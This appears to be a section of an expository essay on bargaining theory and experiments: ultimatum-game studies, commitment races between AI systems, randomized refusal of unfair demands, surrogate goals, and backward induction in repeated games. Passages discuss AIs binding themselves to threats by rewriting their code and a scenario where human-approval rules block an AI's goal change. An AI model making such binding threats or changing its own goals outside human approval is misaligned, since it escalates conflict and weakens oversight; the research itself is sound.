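These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulation has to be perfect, and the simulated system must not be able to tell it from the real thing. Bobble could also show Alice fake code, or change the code afterwards. The simulator always makes the best response to what he learns, so the analysis doesn't cover a Carl who would refuse a bad deal out of anger or principle. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply.

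### Free information in the ultimatum game

Bargaining experiments show how far people depart from that last assumption. Most use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. In the usual version, both get nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this keeps nearly everything.

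The positions reverse if the responder first fixes a minimum acceptable offer and the proposer sees it. The responder should then demand nearly everything, and the proposer should give in, since a small share is better than none.

Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, tested this with free information. The responder chose a minimum acceptable offer, and at the same time the proposer decided whether to see it before making an offer. Looking couldn't hurt a proposer in that round, because the responder couldn't react to the decision. But responders knew that proposers might look, which gave them a reason to ask for more.

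Over time, more proposers chose to look, and more of them used the information to earn as much as they could. But most informed proposers offered exactly the responder's minimum if it was half or less, and refused to offer more than half. In an earlier version of the study, Poulsen and Tan (2004) call this self-servingly fair. These proposers were willing to keep more than half when the responder would allow it, but wouldn't let the responder get more than half.

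Many proposers never looked. Because of this and the refusals, the option to look reduced proposers' average earnings only slightly. Responders gained, but less than predicted, and failed deals wasted more money.

### Choosing not to see a demand

Declining to look had no strategic value in that experiment, because responders couldn't see who had declined. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested what happens when responders can see this. In their study, run at the University of Copenhagen in 2006, 254 people played 15 rounds in fixed roles with randomly chosen partners.

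The players are again Ruth and Carl. Ruth demands some number of points out of 100, and then Carl makes his own demand. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If Carl sees Ruth's demand, the most he can get is what she leaves, so in theory she should ask for 99 or 100. If he can't see it and she knows that, they are in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the obvious way to coordinate.

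Poulsen and Roos compared four versions of the game. In one, Carl always saw the demand. In another, he decided beforehand whether to see it, and Ruth learned his decision before making her demand. In a third, he decided beforehand but Ruth didn't learn his decision. In the last, he decided after she made her demand. In theory, Carl should refuse to look when Ruth can see him refuse, and should look otherwise.

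When Ruth could see the decision, the share of Carls who refused to look rose from under 40 per cent at the start to over 85 per cent by the end, averaging 70.7 per cent over all rounds. The average was 18.2 per cent when the decision was hidden from her and 11.2 per cent when Carl decided after she made her demand. The table gives average points per round.

| | Ruth's demand | Ruth's earnings | Carl's earnings |
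|---|---|---|---|
| Carl always sees the demand | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| Ruth knows that Carl won't look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Ruth knows that Carl will look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden decision, Carl doesn't look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Hidden decision, Carl looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Decision after the demand, Carl doesn't look | 59.5 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| Decision after the demand, Carl looks | 59.5 | 46.3 | 34.6 |

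Refusing to look helped Carl if Ruth knew about it, but hurt him otherwise. When she knew, she asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases, and Carl's demand was usually compatible with hers. When she didn't know, she asked for about 60 on average, so if Carl blindly asked for half, both often got nothing.

The players chose whether to look, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. A fairer comparison includes everyone in the version with the visible decision, whether or not they looked. The Carls in that group averaged about 42 points a round, compared with 34.6 for those who always saw the demand. The Ruths earned slightly less, so most of the Carls' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

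People learned to look when it was useful much more easily than they learned to refuse when looking was harmful. Most looked from the first round in the versions where they should, but needed several rounds to discover that they could gain by visibly refusing. Carls who had earned more after refusing were more likely to refuse again. One would expect this pattern from people who start out treating Ruth's demand as fixed, since looking can only help against a fixed demand. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, an experiment on a related game in which the players didn't know each other's alternatives to a deal, also found that participants seemed to overvalue information greatly and acquired too much of it in every version.

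Many Carls refused to give in even when they saw the demand, contrary to theory. When they always saw it, about 22 per cent refused to make room for a demand of 65, 32 per cent for 70, 35 per cent for 75 and 70 per cent for 80. A demand of 65 therefore earned Ruth about 51 points on average, hardly more than an even split, and a demand of 80 earned her only 24. Carls who refused gave up the points Ruth had left them. Poulsen and Roos attribute this to the same concern for fairness and reciprocity that leads people to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. The refusals also explain why most Ruths had little to gain by asking for much more than half.

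### Showing the proposer a binding minimum

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave responders a visible commitment. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide 12 euros over 16 rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In a third of the sessions, responders set a minimum that the proposer couldn't see. In another third, the minimum was binding, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the remaining third, both sides could set binding minimums at the same time, and each then saw the other's.

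Responders whose minimum was visible demanded less than theory predicts, and were less greedy than proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game. In theory, the two have mirrored incentives, so a responder should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment at about 6.4 euros across both kinds of session, and no responder demanded 10. In the ordinary game, seven proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in all.

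Even with modest demands, responders who alone could commit were earning about 2.3 euros more by the last round than responders in the ordinary game. This cost the proposers very little, and their final earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions. They got a smaller share of each deal, but deals were about 21 percentage points more likely. When only responders could commit, the two sides earned essentially the same in the end, although in theory the responder should have earned five times as much.

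Most proposers who could commit to a share did so, and demanded half, although in theory they had nothing to gain from committing. A proposer who waits can see the responder's minimum and keep everything above it, while one who commits risks making a deal impossible. By the end, nearly everyone on both sides was asking for 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair reached a deal.

So informed proposers gave in to moderate demands, as predicted. When only responders could commit, about a fifth of their commitments were to demands for more than half, and proposers partly learned to accept these as well. Nobody demanded 10, so we don't know how proposers would have treated that demand.

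Chlaß and Miettinen consider why responders asked for so little. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't fit well, because it should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game just as much. Random mistakes could explain the responders' caution, because a proposer loses little by refusing an extreme demand and so is more likely to refuse it by mistake. But mistakes don't explain why proposers committed to half when they would have done better to wait.

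They favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity. People treat a demand that leaves room for an even split as kind and respond generously, but may turn spiteful if it rules one out. The other is a concern for equal opportunity, which makes those with more power to shape the deal feel they owe the other side something. Participants who reasoned in terms of equal rights in a questionnaire on moral judgement tended to behave as the second explanation predicts.

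A responder who cares only about money might also demand only half if she expects proposers to refuse anything more. If every proposer accepts a demand of 6, she earns 6. Demanding 8 earns her more on average only if more than three quarters of proposers accept, and demanding 10 only if more than 60 per cent do. A proposer facing a demand of 10 gets 2 whether he accepts or refuses, so he has no financial reason to accept.

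### A fixed demand and a known willingness to yield

Suppose a proposer in Jena sees that the responder has committed to demanding 8 euros. She can't lower her demand on the computer, and they will never meet again. He gets 4 euros if he gives in and 2 if he refuses. He would be right to conclude that nothing he does will change her demand, and if he wants more money, he should give in.

But the responder chose 8 because of what she expected proposers to do. If she had known that this one would refuse anything above 6, she would have demanded 6, and he would have earned 6 instead of 4. He cannot influence her demand once she has fixed it, but his willingness to yield influences which demand she makes if she knows about it. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, he has pre-policy influence but no post-policy influence. Responding as best he can, as in line 4 of the argument, makes sense once the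 demand is fixed, but it is a poor policy if responders can predict it.

How much this matters depends on whose behaviour the other side can predict. In Chicken, Ruth knows how Carl himself will respond, so all the harm from being someone who always gives in falls on him. The responders in Jena knew nothing about the particular proposer they faced and could rely only on what proposers generally did. A single proposer who refused a demand of 8 would lose 2 euros for certain, and if responders later demanded less as a result, most of the benefit would go to other proposers.

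*Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* finds the same conflict in an evolutionary model where proposers can get information about the minimum offers that responders will accept. Responders end up with a larger share when this information is more reliable and cheaper. Each proposer is better off having the information, but in the long run it hurts proposers as a group, because a proposer who learns a responder's minimum and offers it gains a little from that deal but also helps responders learn that they can ask for more.

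## Committing first and refusing to yield

In the Jena sessions where only responders could commit, a proposer who saw a binding demand could only accept or reject it. If instead both sides can commit, and both know that whoever concludes "I can't change their plan" will yield, each side gains by fixing its own plan before it learns the other's.

### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to credible threats unless the damage to its reputation would be worse than the threatened harm.

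Who commits "first" here depends on what each side has learned about the other, not on when each acts. Suppose Carl will set his demand on Friday without considering Ruth, and on Monday she works out what it will be and plans around it. Carl is the leader, although he acts four days later. Learning about the other side can therefore put a coward at a disadvantage, because it gives in to every commitment it discovers. This gives each side a reason to commit before thinking very hard, but commitments made in ignorance can be incompatible, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

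Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These standards can conflict, for example when Ruth and Carl are dividing 12 acres of land, of which Carl can farm at most 6. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two shares, so each person gets 6 acres. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have had. Ruth could have had 12 acres and Carl 6, so she gets 8 and he gets 4.

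If Carl holds the first view and Ruth the second, he asks for 6 acres and she asks for 8. Each sees the other's request as bullying, which they have both vowed to punish. They therefore fight, even though neither meant to take more than a fair share. If they had held each other's views, Ruth would have asked for 6 acres and Carl for 4, leaving 2 unclaimed.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make bad commitments, because choosing better ones would take more thought, and each agent would worry that the other might commit in the meantime. Each gains by committing early, even though both would be better off if everyone waited. The problem may be worse for AI systems than for people, because an AI could bind itself permanently by changing its code. A friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to bind herself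 to the threat.

### Refusing at random

The main proposed answer is a policy that makes excessive demands unprofitable. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) presents a later version from Yudkowsky's online fiction, in which the responder refuses some unfair demands at random.

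Suppose Ruth and Carl have $10 to divide and Ruth thinks $5 each is fair. If Carl demands $6, she accepts with probability just under 5/6, so he averages just under $5. In general, she accepts a demand for *d* dollars with probability just under 5/*d*. The table rounds these figures.

| Carl demands | Ruth accepts | Carl's average | Ruth's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
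| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Refusing every demand above $5 would deter Carl just as well, but Ruth would get nothing whenever he made such a demand by mistake or out of stubbornness. A reader of Samin's post proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that an offer of $4 out of $10 succeeds 40 per cent of the time. That also makes $5 Carl's best demand, but it rejects more offers than necessary.

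The same method works in Chicken. If Carl has committed to going straight, Ruth can swerve with probability just under two thirds, which keeps his average payoff just below the 3 he would get if they both swerved. They would then crash about one time in three, which is a serious drawback. But if a crash were worth −100 to Carl instead of 1, she could swerve 99 per cent of the time and still deter him.

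Ruth needs a commitment of her own to carry this out, since $4 is better than nothing once Carl has made his demand. Carl also has to know her policy, and he can learn little from a single refusal about how likely she was to refuse. If he can make a second offer, he can exploit the policy by demanding $9 and offering to take $5 whenever she refuses. If she accepts the second offer, he averages about $7.22. Ruth can prevent this by refusing all later offers, but she would also lose deals with people who had good reasons to improve their terms, such as learning that their alternatives were worse than they had thought.

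### Different ideas of fairness

Carl may sincerely believe that $6 is his fair share. Ruth doesn't have to find out whether he does, because her policy gives him no reason to exaggerate. They fail to agree one time in six, and each ends up with less than either of them considers fair.

With the 12 acres, random refusal means that Ruth and Carl fight only some of the time instead of every time. If Ruth demands 8 acres, Carl accepts with probability just under 6/8, because he thinks 6 is fair for her. She averages about 6 acres and he averages about 3. If Carl makes the demand instead, he asks for 6 acres and Ruth accepts with probability just under 4/6, so each averages about 4. The further apart their views of fairness are, the more often they fail to agree. One of Samin's commenters warned that in complicated real disputes, the losses could be almost as bad as if neither side ever gave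 in. Ruth could reduce the losses by moving towards Carl's view after repeated failures, but then he could gain by holding out for an extreme division.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other considers that side's fair share. Ruth would get 6 acres and Carl 4, which is better for both than random refusal. But Ruth would get 6 acres whether she allowed Carl 4 or only 1, so she could hurt him out of spite, or threaten to, without losing any land herself. Under Yudkowsky's approach, a side that reduces the other's share also loses something. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises and generalises that approach by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited.

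### Committing to a policy first

Critics argue that this turns a race to commit to demands into a race to commit to policies. One, commenting on Samin's post, pointed out that threateners and their targets face much the same problem. Ruth wants a policy that doesn't depend on Carl's, so that he will adapt to her, and Carl has the same reason to demand $9 whatever her policy is. The critic accepted that some differences, such as the targets' ability to cooperate with one another, might favour the targets, but thought others might favour the threateners.

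The dispute resumed when DiGiovanni (2026) published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. Samin commented that smart agents would solve the problem straightforwardly. DiGiovanni replied that Samin had shown only that it is irrational to threaten someone known to refuse at random. Carl might have committed earlier, when he expected Ruth to have a different policy.

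Whether Ruth's policy deters Carl depends on how often he expects people to give in. Suppose one person in ten accepts any demand, everyone else follows Ruth's policy, and Carl can't tell them apart. Demanding $9 then earns him about $5.40 on average, which is better than asking for $5. To deter him, the others would have to lower the rate at which they accept $9 from about 56 per cent to about 51. If three people in ten accept anything, that rate would have to be below 37 per cent. If more than five in nine accept anything, the others can't deter him, because he averages over $5 even if they all refuse.

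*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the race because an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can think for as long as it likes before looking. It should then choose a moderate demand and punish overlapping demands in proportion to the overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both finish with 47 per cent, so together they lose 6 per cent of the pie through their misjudgement.

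Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw in its argument. Ruth could make an exception to her policy and yield to anyone who committed without foreseeing the exception. This would spare her some fights, and it couldn't encourage those people to commit, since they hadn't foreseen it. But then an opponent who commits blindly to an extreme demand wins after all. A commenter had already argued that if greedy people pretended to have committed blindly, Ruth would come to suspect everyone who appeared to have done so, and would refuse them all. The author thought this might be a better argument than the post's own, provided that even a simple opponent could anticipate some of Ruth's reasoning, but was less sure than before that these races would end fairly.

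### Commitments that may fail

Economists have studied commitment as a bargaining tactic since Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). They usually assume that commitments are less reliable than the ones Kokotajlo fears. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) first formalized the subject, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) reworks that model. In this model, two people announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns whether backing down would cost nothing or more than the whole amount being divided. If the high cost has probability *q*, both people face it with probability *q*², in which case neither backs down and both get nothing.

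Dutta shows that this deadlock can occur in equilibrium for any *q* between 0 and 1, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if *q* is below one half. To see why unreliable commitments make the risk unavoidable, let *q* be 0.2 and suppose Carl demands $5 of the $10. Ruth could also demand $5, but suppose she asks for $6.50 instead.

| | Probability | Ruth gets |
|---|---|---|
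| Only Ruth is stuck, so Carl backs down | 16% | $6.50 |
| Only Carl is stuck, so Ruth backs down | 16% | $5.00 |
| Neither is stuck, so they meet halfway | 64% | $5.75 |
| Both are stuck | 4% | $0 |

Ruth averages $5.52, which is more than an even split would give her. Carl backs down when he can, because backing down earns him $4.10 on average and standing firm earns him $4.00. Ruth is tempted to make the greedy demand because she can usually back out of it, and Carl is tempted in the same way.

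Dutta also considers the case where the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range and becomes public before anyone has to do so, like the votes a political leader would lose by retreating. Disagreement then often disappears. An extreme demand leaves the other side so little that it would rather stand firm, so a more modest demand is more likely to succeed.

### Pretending to be immovable

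In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose instead that a few people are obstinate by nature, always demanding the same share and never accepting less. Everyone else would give in to someone they knew was obstinate, so ordinary people pretend to be obstinate too. If both sides do this, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in even though delay hurts both.

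Levin (2006), in lecture notes that share Abreu and Gul's title, gives formulas for a simple case. Suppose Ruth and Carl each demand $6 of the $10, each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, and each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5 per cent. Carl can have $4 now by giving in, so waiting a week costs him 20 cents. If Ruth gives in first, he gets $2 more. Waiting and giving in are therefore equally good for him if she has a 10 per cent chance of giving in each week, and the same is true for her. In the only equilibrium, each gives in at that rate.

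Only ordinary people give in, so each week that passes makes it more likely that the other side is obstinate.

| Weeks without a deal | Chance that Carl would have held out this long | Chance that he is obstinate if he has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 37% | 3% |
| 20 | 14% | 7% |
| 30 | 5% | 20% |
| 40 | 2% | 55% |
| 46 | 1% | 100% |

By week 46, any player who could give in has done so, so if neither has, each is certain that the other is obstinate. If Ruth decides in the first week that Carl is immovable, she is almost certainly wrong, but giving in then costs her nothing on average, because an ordinary player can expect $4 whichever week she plans to give in, up to week 46. The pair therefore lose about $2 to delay. The chance that both are obstinate and never agree is one in 10,000.

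A larger demand can weaken the person who makes it. If Ruth asks for $7 instead, Carl gets only $3 by giving in, so he loses less by waiting and gains more if she gives in first. In equilibrium, Ruth has to give in immediately with a probability of 68 per cent. She still averages $4, but Carl's average rises from $4 to about $5.05.

Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy shrinks to zero. In that limit, the shares depend only on patience if there are enough possible obstinate demands to imitate. Equally patient players get half each, and a player who loses value from delay twice as fast as the other gets a third. A near-even split can therefore emerge without any shared idea of fairness. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports laboratory tests of this model in which people imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

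These models are less severe than Kokotajlo's race because an ordinary player can still give in after a clash. DiGiovanni's agenda covers the case where neither side can. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each might find out too late that the other had done the same.

### Making failed bargaining less costly

The agenda proposes a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The parties agree to reduce the damage if bargaining fails, but keep bargaining as though it would be as bad as before. They can do this without agreeing on what is fair.

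A surrogate goal is one example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. Suppose Carl might threaten to burn down Ruth's house unless she pays him. She adopts a policy of paying to protect a worthless statue just as often as she would pay to protect the house. If Carl would rather smash the statue than burn the house, he threatens the statue instead. He gets paid as often as before, but when Ruth refuses, she loses only the statue.

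The parties can also agree to renegotiate after a clash. If Ruth and Carl have both demanded $6 and would otherwise destroy the whole $10, they could commit in advance to a fallback that gives each at least $4, the amount they would have got by giving in. This is always possible, because when two demands add up to more than the total, the amounts the parties would get by giving in add up to less than the total.

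But making a clash less harmful may encourage larger demands. With the $4 fallback, Carl never does worse by demanding $6 than by accepting Ruth's demand for $6, so he has no reason to demand less. Expecting this, Ruth may refuse the agreement unless she can be confident that he would have demanded just as much without it. DiGiovanni regards the exact form of this condition as an open question. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agreements that rest on commitments the parties can verify afterwards, and shows that even deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard.

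DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such agreements by default, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, which would bring back some of the pressure to act early. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni outlines tests for whether current models reason in ways that would rule these agreements out.

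### When yielding is right

An agent should yield when it would have faced the same demand whatever policy it was known to have. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because the boulder would have fallen even if the driver were known never to swerve. A homeowner should pay the mortgage even though the bank will otherwise take the house, because the bank forecloses to recover its money and would do so even if it knew the borrower would never pay.

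The test applies to whoever set the demand, who may not be the person delivering it. Arguing with a customer-service worker who has no power to grant refunds is useless. But if the company took that power away because it expects customers to give up, the refusal depends on how customers behave, and a customer known to persist might have faced a different policy.

Samin and the critics disagree about demands that people make because they expect others in general to yield, without considering Ruth in particular. Samin thinks Ruth should resist these demands too. Under the exception in the 2025 post, she would yield, because her policy didn't affect the demand. The condition supports yielding only if the person would have made the same demand after learning that she would resist, so it isn't enough that they didn't know her policy.

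Ruth often can't tell whether a person's demand depends on her policy. Suppose some people demand $6 regardless, while the rest learn her policy and choose a whole-dollar demand in response. If she always yields, those who learn her policy demand $9 and leave her $1. If she refuses at random, they demand $5. Refusing at random costs her about 67 cents on average against each person whose demand is fixed, but gains her $4 against each person who adapts. She therefore does better by refusing at random unless more than six in seven of the people she meets demand $6 regardless.

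## Repeated games and influence on later rounds

If Ruth and Carl expect to meet again, Ruth's move today can influence what Carl does next time. But according to a well-known argument, it can't if they both know which meeting will be the last.

### When both players know the last round

Suppose the agent and its opponent play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both are rational and care only about their own total payoff. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, a condition called common knowledge.

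1. Round ten has no later round to influence, so both defect.
2. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now. Cooperating can't earn them anything later, so both defect.
3. The same reasoning then applies to round eight, round seven and so on, back to round one.

Game theorists call this backward induction. It leaves each player with 10 points instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout. The no-influence conclusion is a step in the proof. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) write in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a rational player must foresee that the present choice "cannot influence the future course of the game".

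Selten's *The chain store paradox* (1978) applied the argument to a company with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Chain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
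| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses backward reasoning to show that the chain can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few. In the last town the chain will share the market, because it has nobody left to frighten. The last rival knows this and will enter whatever happened before, so a price war in the 19th town gains the chain nothing. The same holds for the 18th town, and so on back to the first. Fighting seems worthwhile because, if three price wars kept out the other 17 rivals, the chain would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing every market.

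In an earlier version of the paper, Selten (1974) called the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

### What a surprise should tell the other player

Step 2 relies on both players being certain about round ten whatever happens in round nine. Suppose Ruth cooperates in round one, which a rational player would never do according to the argument. Carl might decide she made a mistake and still expect her to defect from then on, in which case her move would have had no influence on him. Or he might decide she isn't the kind of player he took her for and may go on cooperating if he does, which would give him a reason to cooperate.

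The proof requires Carl to treat every unexpected move as a mistake. Even if Ruth has cooperated eight times in a row, he must still be certain that she will defect in the last two rounds. Bagwell's follower also kept his prediction despite contrary evidence, but he could attribute that evidence to a faulty signal, whereas Carl has seen Ruth's moves accurately.

Carl can't determine which interpretation to choose just by assuming that Ruth is rational. If he would take cooperation as a sign that she will keep cooperating, a rational Ruth has a reason to cooperate in round one, so her cooperation would not be evidence that she is irrational. If he would treat it as a slip, she has no such reason. Whether she can influence him therefore depends on how he would explain a move that, according to the theory, he will never see.

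Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should instead assign a probability to every later choice and work backwards from the end. In the first town, a price war costs the chain 2 compared with sharing the market, but the chain earns an extra 3 for each later rival that stays out. With 19 towns to go, the war pays for itself if it raises each later rival's chance of staying out by just over 3.5 percentage points. Under backward induction, that increase is exactly zero. Kamiński (2017) writes that the chain-store game, similar games and experiments greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games.

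### How a small doubt restores influence

Suppose Carl thinks Ruth plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. He is choosing between two policies for a game of *n* rounds.

| | Ruth plays tit-for-tat | Ruth always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Carl always defects | *n* + 4 | *n* |
| Carl cooperates until she defects, then always defects | 3*n* | *n* − 1 |

The second policy risks only one point but can gain him about two points a round. It is better on average if *q* is larger than 1/(2*n* − 3), which is about 6 per cent in a ten-round game.

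This calculation assumes that Ruth defects if she isn't a tit-for-tat player. Kreps and colleagues showed that she has good reason not to. If she defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, Carl learns that she isn't one. Backward induction then applies, and she gets 1 a round until the end. As long as she copies Carl's moves, he can't rule out that she is a tit-for-tat player, so he has a reason to keep cooperating.

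Kreps and colleagues proved that, in every equilibrium of the kind they consider, an ordinary Ruth plays exactly like a tit-for-tat player while enough rounds remain. With the payoffs used here, their formula requires more than 6/*q* + 2 remaining rounds. If *q* is 10 per cent, she copies Carl whenever more than 62 rounds remain, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she does so for at least the first 938. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the game. They note that it is far from exact, and that cooperation may last much longer than it guarantees.

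The method came from work on Selten's game by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. With the payoffs above, the last rival stays out if the chance of a price war is more than one half. Suppose a few chains always fight, and nobody can tell which. With two towns left, an ordinary chain will sometimes fight so that the last rival takes it for one of these. A rival who expects this stays out if the chance that the chain always fights is more than one quarter. With three towns left, the threshold is one eighth, and it halves with each additional town. A 1 per cent chance that the chain always fights therefore keeps rivals out of the first 14 towns.

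Carl may cooperate even when he knows that Ruth is not a tit-for-tat player. In another case that Kreps and colleagues describe, she isn't sure that he knows, so she copies his moves in the hope of deceiving him. He pretends to be deceived because he earns more that way. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible.

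But not every doubt about a player leads to cooperation. Suppose Carl only suspects that Ruth enjoys cooperating with people who cooperate, while everyone knows that he has ordinary preferences. Both players then defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but they may also fail to, because each cooperates only if they expect the other to. So an agent can't assume that uncertainty about it will always give it influence, because the uncertainty must also give the other side a reason to respond.

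### How people play when they know the last round

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this reputation model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. For *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with students at New York University.

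The students played up to 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. A game lasted four or eight rounds, depending on the session. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the "difficult" version, they earned 87 and 5.

The table's second column gives the lowest chance of meeting a conditional cooperator at which starting to cooperate is worthwhile, calculated as in the comparison of Carl's two policies. The other columns give the percentage of students who cooperated.

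| | Chance needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1 | 19.5 | 3.2 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3 | 57.1 | 4.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0 | 45.2 | 3.8 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7 | 88.2 | 3.0 |

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round. Cooperation was close to zero in the last round but much higher in the first. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions would need the same chance, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although one had twice as many rounds. This counts against the common explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason back through so many steps. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation because there is more to gain from it.

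With experience, most students settled on cooperating until a planned round and defecting after that. In the easy eight-round games, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57 per cent in the first game to 89 per cent in the last. Someone who expects a partner to defect from round seven does best to defect from round six. Among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten games. The students thus followed the steps of backward induction, but very slowly and through experience.

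Meanwhile, the students were also learning not to defect haphazardly in early rounds, which raised cooperation there. These opposite trends explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict one another. To see where the process might end, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could still be above 80 per cent after many games, but it was slowly declining. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10 per cent.

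In simulations without the most cooperative students, cooperation broke down faster, as the theory of Kreps and colleagues would suggest, but the effect seemed to be limited. Such people had a larger role in a longer experiment, reported in *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came progressively earlier in the games for several days, but cooperation then stabilised, which the study attributes to a group of players who kept cooperating.

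### When there is no known end

If Ruth and Carl don't know which round will be the last, they can't use backward induction, which starts from the last round. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value to Ruth now of a point in the next round. It is less than 1 if she is impatient or if the game might end before then. If she is perfectly patient but each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, *δ* is 0.9.

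Suppose Carl cooperates until Ruth defects and then defects forever. If she always cooperates, her total is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains her 2 points now but loses her 2 in every later round, so the later rounds together must count for at least as much as the present one.

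Tit-for-tat requires more patience because Carl forgives her. Ruth can defect once, accept 0 in the next round while he retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. That gives her 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so cooperating is better only if *δ* is at least 2/3.

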